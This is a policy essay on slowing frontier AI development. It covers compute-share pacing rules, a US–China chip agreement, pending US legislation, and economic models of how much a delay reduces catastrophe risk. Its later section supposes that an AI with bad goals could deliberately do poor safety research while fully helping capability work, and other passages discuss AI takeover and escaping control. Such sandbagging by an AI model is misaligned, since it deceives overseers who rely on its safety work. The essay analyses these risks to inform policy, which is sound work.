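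A pacing rule of the kind Ball describes seems far from what most of the public wants. The 64% of Americans who thought in September that AI was developing too fast were judging its current speed, so a rule that only prevented a sudden explosion in capabilities could leave most of them unhappy. Politicians might then face pressure to go further, which would help people who think modest pacing is too weak.

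In September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let third parties verify it. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. By then Altman had acknowledged discussing the need for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

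Competitors who agree to delay their products could break antitrust law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects some government-supervised agreements between companies. AI labs could then fund independent evaluators and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond admits that this leaves the problem of China for later.

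### Four ways to slow American laboratories

The most detailed domestic proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options that the project's researchers worked out in about a week. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving towards the more difficult, but not using both the second and the third.

| Option | Rule | Enforcement | Main weakness |
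|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve outside customers | Auditors check that companies train nothing new | Companies could prepare training data in advance |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors check the split, and companies publish their safety work | Most of the extra time comes before AI is very dangerous |
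| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors review what models are doing | It may be unclear what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company may run, for example, at most a 1% existential risk a month | Independent assessors estimate the risk | Companies or officials could influence the estimates |

Under the rule, the imaginary laboratory that used 60% of its compute for customers, 35% for capability research and 5% for safety would have 5% left for capability research, a seventh of what it had. At the recent pace of growth, it would need about eighteen months to restore the original amount of compute for that research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would, which reduces the setback to about eleven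 months.

Companies would have to publish their safety work because auditors would struggle to tell it from capability research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the results with its rivals. Too much openness could make the research less useful, though, since companies would keep their best code out of it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, testing which exceptions work, and raising the share later. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, or else the compute reserved for customers could help improve the next model.

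Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably get a new model before laboratories could use it for AI research. Laboratories now use new models before the public sees them, so the rule would give outsiders a better chance of noticing that the alignment window was closing. If models improved slowly, the rule would barely hold laboratories back, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. People who doubt that AI research will speed up therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

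The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit in principle, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But a limit of 1% a month is high. The researchers suppose that AI has a 75% chance of taking over if development runs at full speed, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about seventeen months (1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40). By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Many voters would probably be appalled by a legal limit of 1% a month, even if it were much safer than having no limit.

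The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its researchers' median forecasts for when companies will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start sooner, but they all support moderate trials now, such as reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety.

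They think the United States could require pacing with almost no preparation. They estimate that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American laboratories stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Domestic pacing could therefore last about a year before the United States had to speed up again or reach an agreement with China.

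### A deal with China

The same group's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would verifiably slow AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040, while several companies in several countries advanced slowly. AI companies would publish nearly everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

Neither country would have to trust the other. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in secure data centers that both could audit. This should be possible while only a few companies can design advanced chips.

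The plan could make things worse if it collapsed, because companies could suddenly race using the huge stock of chips that the agreement had kept out of frontier research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this race would be much faster and more dangerous than one without the plan. That matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is almost certain, but a lot to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow. The AI Futures Project proposes to address the problem by making sure each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. This might deter cheating, but it would be hard to persuade voters worried about their power bills to support it.

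### The case for smaller steps

IFP accepts that automated AI research could be dangerous but is wary of slowing it. It worries that if the risks start to appear, the public will demand action and unprepared politicians will resort to "draconian" measures. It cites the proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also deprive doctors, scientists and businesses of computing power.

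Under this version of pacing, companies would move staff and compute out of the riskiest automated research only after they crossed a threshold set in advance. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

IFP sets out five criteria for near-term policies. They should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
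- be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating powers that officials are likely to misuse.

A ban on data centers fails the first two. The AI Futures Project's compute shares do better, because most compute would still go to customers and the rule would apply to every frontier company. But the shares would be expensive if the danger never appeared. The risk limit is the easiest to misuse. The AI Futures Project admits that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

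Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. Companies would disclose how much of their research AI is doing. Government and industry would develop ways to verify how chips are used, and build a data center to demonstrate these methods. The United States would tighten export controls to extend its lead, and discuss guidelines and verification with China. These steps seem sensible on almost any view of AI, and they would make a stricter rule easier to enforce later. But none requires a lab to slow down, so they would lengthen the alignment window only if someone used the tools in time.

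### How far politics had moved by December 2026

By September, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a full frontier AI law, but none of the three laws limits what companies can build.

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

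The power over development would cover what a ban on release misses, but the word "imminent" could seriously limit it. A model that automates AI research might not be able to hurt anybody itself, though it could help produce one that can. The law would also take time to work. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the new Commerce official would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing assessors. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, the rules would be due around the end of that year.

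Anthropic had been circulating a weaker alternative, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, and could seek one only for a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Evaluators could take payment from the laboratories they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

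Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that these evaluators would need no license and might compete to offer the easiest audit. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Both Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does think Anthropic's bill has better provisions on security and automated research than the FRONTIER Act.

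Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary government power. During the summer, the Trump administration restricted the release of frontier models with few published rules, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks, Nolan reports. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The episode shows a risk of relying on whichever policy is ready when public alarm creates an opportunity for a law, since that policy may have been drafted by a company with good lawyers.

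Senators were also working on proposals. One September draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework with a role for federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation, and Congress had passed none of these proposals by December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January if this Congress doesn't pass it.

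President Trump's position on AI changed several times. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Solender reports. Three weeks later, he announced a task force on superintelligence led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the United States from falling far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He has moved from dismissing the danger to acknowledging some of it, but he could still veto a strong bill.

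The industry has also spent heavily on elections. The political network Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future achieved little in the 2026 elections, but money can still matter in Congress, where lobbyists follow the details of bills much more closely than most voters do.

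On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes both the United States and China. But the proposal would not limit AI capabilities, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

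### Why acting late may fail

Barnett argues that governments could decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. His plan builds on MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would verify its limits on training by tracking chips. The plan works only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips and governments know where those clusters are.

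Better algorithms gradually undermine the first condition. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slowest rate, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years, and at the fastest rate, they would be enough in about twenty months. Inspectors can easily find 100,000 chips, but 100 would fit in an ordinary office building.

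The second condition fails if chips spread too widely. Most are still in a few large data centers, but smuggling and legal sales are increasing the number elsewhere. Governments might also stockpile chips secretly if they expected a ban. Even a small share of the world's chips, if untracked, could be enough for a dangerous training run.

Limits on training cannot contain a catastrophically dangerous model that a company has already trained. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster. Deletion is also hard to prove, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A rival government would have to assume that a copy survived, and might build its own model in response.

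The political obstacles also grow. As businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, they would lose more from restraining it. AI companies get richer and lobby harder, and could use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

A backlash would affect some of these obstacles much more than others. The middle column gives Barnett's ratings.

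| Obstacle | How hard to reverse | Probable effect of a backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI and public support for it | Difficult | Reduces support, but reduces dependence only if people and firms use less AI |
| Influence of AI companies | Reversible | Weakens it, especially at elections |
| States refusing inspections | Reversible | Could make American leaders more willing, but does little to persuade China |
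| Spread of chips | Difficult | None, or makes it worse if companies build abroad |
| Better algorithms | Almost impossible | None, unless it leads to limits on research |
| Dangerous models that nobody can verifiably delete | Almost impossible | None once such a model exists |

Barnett rightly suggests that job losses could offset public support for AI, but companies that replaced staff with AI would also find it harder to stop using it. Layoffs could therefore strengthen both voters' support for restraint and employers' opposition to it. Unlike an attempt to shut AI down, a pacing rule that let companies keep using existing models would avoid much of this conflict.

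Public opinion in China may be much more favorable to AI. A reply to *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of Chinese respondents were excited about products that use AI, compared with 34% of Americans. The Chinese government could still agree to a slowdown because it feared losing control of AI or losing the race, but probably not in response to popular anger.

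Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments might recognize one only after passing it, so he wants them to start monitoring AI and keep chip production concentrated before they decide whether to impose any restraints. These measures are technical and unlikely to attract much public interest. Anyone hoping to use public anger over jobs or data centers would have to attach these measures to a bill that people already cared about, while dangerous models still needed data centers large enough to detect.

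## How much safety a delay buys, and when it must come

A delay improves safety most if it comes once AI can do useful alignment research and laboratories use the extra time for that research. A recession or a ban on data centers guarantees neither. Even a well-timed delay could achieve little if rivals keep going, or if laboratories make up the lost time as soon as the delay ends.

### Whether to save restraint for the window

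Carlsmith argues that if only limited restraint is possible, it should be saved for the window, when large numbers of AI systems could do the extra safety work. Before the window opens, human researchers would have to do nearly all of that work. After it closes, people would spend the extra time alongside systems that could already overpower them.

But he isn't sure that the budget is limited. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would practice coordinating, build part of an inspection system, and come to see slowing down as a normal policy. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and stop at the last second. Stopping in the window is frightening too, because the systems at that stage are nearly dangerous and can probably speed up research on their successors.

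The AI Futures Project adds that a government that plans to wait might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the agreed milestone when AI passed the next one. Yet the group sees a drawback to slowing down too early. If a rule limits capability research to a fixed share of compute, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly limited. The group would rather have that time later, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI can get more done each month.

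I think these arguments are mostly compatible. A mild rule before the window opens would train inspectors and set a precedent, and a strict rule could follow while the window is open. But voters who had made sacrifices for an early slowdown and seen no benefit might refuse to support another.

### A timing example

Suppose time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubles four times between the window's opening and its close. At seven months per doubling, the window lasts 28 months. Now suppose a shock halves the growth of compute, so each doubling takes 14 months.

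| When progress is slow | Calculation | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the window opens | 4 × 7 | 28 months |
| From halfway through the window | 2 × 7 + 2 × 14 | 42 months |
| Throughout the window | 4 × 14 | 56 months |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how many doublings separate the window's edges. But whatever the numbers, a slowdown before the window opens only postpones it, while a slowdown inside the window lengthens it. In this example, each slow month inside the window adds half a month. A two-year recession inside the window would stretch it from 28 months to 40. If the recession began a year before the window opened, the window would last 34 months. If the recession ended before the window opened, the window would start a year late and still last 28 months.

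### A model of what the extra months are worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much safety such months could add. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. This period roughly matches the alignment window, except that danger rises throughout it instead of appearing when the window closes. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

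At full speed, a laboratory in the model uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of capability research, and better models make that research another ten times faster by the end of the period. Progress is therefore slow at first and then extremely fast, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three months.

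Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. When a laboratory devotes the usual 5% of its compute to safety, a month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. More compute helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. A laboratory that moved all its compute into safety would use 20 times as much for this research but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

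Danger comes both from having a model and from building a stronger one:

danger this month = (danger of running the current model + danger per capability step × steps taken this month) × share of danger that safety knowledge hasn't removed

A model in use could turn against its operators in any month, so the total risk of running it grows with time. Moving to a more capable model adds a separate risk that depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. Suppose running a model carries a 1% risk each month and moving to the next one carries a 5% risk. If the laboratory waits six months before moving on, its total risk is about 11%, and if it waits a year, about 16%. The slower schedule is safer only if the laboratory learns enough in the extra six months to more than offset the added risk.

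Gan asks whether a government could promise to keep the total risk from three frontier companies below about 5% a month while delaying development by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve its danger 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The safety work alone would fit within the government's 30 months (the original 18 plus the year's delay), but the laboratory also has to develop the model in that time.

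The policy Gan studies most closely starts by devoting all compute to safety research for a year. The laboratory then follows its original development schedule, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original pace of capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The rest goes to safety, and customers get none until the end of the 30 months. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

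The comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit. The 8% assumes that safety research is only 69% as productive as in the full-speed case, the lowest productivity at which both of the policy's promises hold. If it is equally productive, the risk is 2%. Less extreme versions of the policy also do well. If the laboratory spends seven and a half months on safety alone and then gives 39% of its compute to customers, the risk is again 8%, but with safety research at full productivity.

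A bigger problem is that the 75% risk, and the 40% risk with regulation, are the AI Futures Project's suppositions. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that a delay makes AI safer, so it can't be evidence for that. It is useful for working out what else would be true if the AI Futures Project were right. Gan says the inputs aren't estimates, and cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is only 5% to 10%.

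### Less compute, or the same compute used differently

A backlash that blocks data centers slows the growth of compute, while one that produces a pacing rule could move existing compute out of capability research. Gan's model can be used to compare the two.

The last row of the table shows a rule Gan tested, which allots 7.7% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety and the rest to customers. The rows on slower growth are rough calculations with Gan's equations, assuming the laboratory keeps its usual 50%, 5% and 45% split. In Gan's main model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets. The last column uses a variant in which it also depends on the amount of compute.

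| Effect of the backlash | Delay to the end of the period | Risk if only safety's share matters | Risk if the amount matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% | 75% |
| Compute grows half as fast | 4.5 months | 71% | 76% |
| Compute stops growing | 14 months | 63% | 79% |
| Compute moves from capability research to safety and customers | 12 months | 16% | 4% |

Halving compute growth doubled the window in the timing example, but here it lengthens the takeoff period by only a quarter, because better models keep speeding up research even when new chips arrive slowly. If AI automates its own development, a crash or a construction ban would therefore extend the window by less than the simpler example suggests.

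The extra time is also less useful. The laboratory learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it spends longer exposed to each dangerous model. It also has fewer chips for safety. Suppose it starts with one unit of compute and uses half of it for capability research. A year later it would normally have four units, so it could keep capability research at half a unit and have 3.5 left for safety and customers. If compute hasn't grown, it has only half a unit left for both.

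In the last column, the shortage slows safety research so much that stopping the growth of compute makes catastrophe slightly more likely. I suspect this column fits experiments on frontier models, which need a lot of compute, better than theoretical work, which needs little. Neither column includes the possibility that a laboratory short of chips would cut safety research's share of them first.

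The benefit of a pause also depends on where the freed compute goes. In Gan's model, a year's pause in capability research reduces the risk to about 20% if the freed compute goes to safety, but only to about 63% if it goes to customers. A protest movement could win the second kind of pause and reasonably consider it a success, yet miss most of the benefit.

Some of the benefit doesn't require any delay. If the laboratory raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute by taking all of the increase from customers' share, the risk falls to about 46% and every new model arrives on time. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers where the compute for safety research should come from. Taking it from capability research instead slows the frontier and lets customers keep their share. Businesses that rely on AI would probably accept this more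 readily, and it would leave more time for everything else a government has to do.

### How much a year has to achieve

Delay has drawbacks even if it works perfectly. People die while they wait for medicines that safe superintelligence might have provided, and other disasters remain possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a slowdown of more than a few years is rarely worth it if we consider only the interests of people alive today.

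In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI is roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay would be worth it to someone who cares mainly about humanity's future if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, the delay would have to cut that risk by about 1 percentage point.

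Gan's compute rule would easily pass this test, even with a much lower starting risk, since the same proportional reduction would cut a 5% risk to about 0.7%. But each further year of delay would probably reduce the risk by less than the last, and Carlsmith warns against demanding near certainty before development resumes.

### Early or late inside the window

In Gan's main results, the best time to slow down is the very start of the takeoff period, which seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down later. At the start, the current model isn't very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and nearly all the danger is still ahead, so new safety knowledge can reduce much of it. By about month 16 of the full-speed schedule, an extra month at the usual safety share does more harm than good, because the laboratory is already running a dangerous model and little development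 remains for new knowledge to make safer.

This result assumes that safety research done with early models is as productive as research done with later ones, and that the early findings still apply to much more capable systems. Gan also tried a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, while half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the start to about month nine, but waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% instead of 30%.

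Both starting points come after AI has automated software engineering, so they are consistent with Carlsmith's advice to save restraint for the window. They also suggest acting near the start of the window, because in this example a government that pauses too early loses a few percentage points, while one that waits for unmistakable danger could make matters worse by pausing.

### How long rivals would allow

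The AI Futures Project expects that a lead of about six months could give the United States a year before China caught up, and Gan (2026) explains how in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer.

In a simple version where the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the result is:

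catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If copying supplies half, the lead lasts about eight months, and if it supplies none, six. The 12-month figure is therefore only as reliable as the claim that China's progress depends mostly on American work, which nobody has measured directly.

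The leader might not have to stop completely. In Gan's fuller model, it stays ahead for good if it keeps about 0.9% of its growing compute on capability research, because the follower is slow at its own research and can't copy models that don't exist yet. But the lead shrinks in the meantime, which leaves less room for a later pause. A monthly risk limit, or a rule that laboratories use older models for research, makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the global risk in this model, because both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

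If poor security lets China steal American models soon after companies train them, racing gives the United States a smaller lead than it seems to. The AI Futures Project suggests that American laboratories could end up further ahead if they slowed down and spent the time improving their security.

An agreement between the two countries could last longer than a pause by one of them, but it would become harder to keep over time because compute continues to grow while both sides wait. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of waiting it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would find it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

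Gan finds that a two-year mutual pause could cut the global risk of catastrophe to 7%, compared with 80% if both countries raced. But both figures assume that the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 79% even with the pause, so the 7% is hard to rely on.

Carlsmith raises another problem with resuming development under an international agreement. A national regulator can examine a company's evidence of safety in confidence, but an international regulator would probably employ people from rival countries, and the evidence could reveal methods those countries want to copy.

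Smaller competitors would also gain ground. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, which would also be the most valuable years for alignment research.

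Competition inside a country limits what public pressure on a single company can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for customers. When one slows down, the others slow down less, so the industry gets much less safety than a common rule would provide. A voluntary safety agreement may not slow development either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, an agreement like this leaves the race as fast as before.

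### What happens when a slowdown ends

The time gained from a pause can disappear quickly afterwards. Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for a year at the start of Gan's takeoff period, then returns to spending half its compute on it. Its compute has quadrupled during the pause, so it now does research twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. It reaches the end of the period only about five months late. To keep the full year's delay, it would have to spend only an eighth of its compute on capability research when it resumed.

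This is a strong argument for a rule that continues after the pause. Carlsmith similarly thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause followed by an unchanged race. He would prefer safety standards at each new level of capability, so that a laboratory could advance when it met them and would have to slow down again when it didn't.

The rebound isn't always harmful in Gan's model. Even if safety research achieved nothing, an early one-year pause would lower the risk by about five percentage points, because the laboratory would later spend less time at the most dangerous levels. But this result follows from the assumption that a capability step is equally dangerous at any speed. I don't find that very plausible, because a laboratory that rushes has less time to test each model and correct its mistakes. Gan acknowledges that the rebound could add to the risk if haste makes each step more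 dangerous.

The size of the rebound depends on what caused the slowdown. A rule against using chips for capability research leaves a large stock of working chips, which companies could redirect to that research within days if the rule collapsed. A ban on new data centers leaves fewer chips ready to use, although companies might store some or install them abroad. In either case, researchers would keep having ideas and testing the ones that need less compute, and they could apply all of these at once when the restriction ended.

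### If safety research is unproductive

Everything so far assumes that more time and compute can improve safety. Carlsmith sees two main reasons they might not, even if the window exists. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, in which case they can't train AI to do such research well. And an AI with bad goals could deliberately do poor safety work while helping fully with capability research.

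Gan's results get much worse as safety research becomes less productive. If its productivity is below 57% of the assumed value, no policy can meet both the monthly risk ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. At a quarter of the assumed value, the compute rule lowers the risk by only 15 percentage points, compared with 59 in the main case. A strict monthly ceiling then raises the total risk by 20 points, because danger accumulates during the more than four years that development is held back while researchers struggle to make the next step safe enough. If safety research achieves nothing, the compute rule raises the risk from 75% to about 80%.

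Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment might take this as a reason to stop for much longer, since a short slowdown would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. Waiting would be far less dangerous if the labs stopped before those models existed.

There are also reasons for optimism. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, AI did far better than two human researchers on an alignment problem, though the problem had an easily measured score. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Neither provides an estimate of how much a month of research would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which Gan's model requires.

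Better measurements would therefore be useful before anyone imposes a long slowdown. The AI Futures Project's proposed trials of a minimum share for safety research could show which kinds of work benefit from more compute. Researchers could then test whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. In Gan's example, if a government has to allow for safety research being only 69% as productive as assumed, it must give up 13% of the value customers would get from AI over five years to keep both promises. If it could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, it would give up only about 4%.
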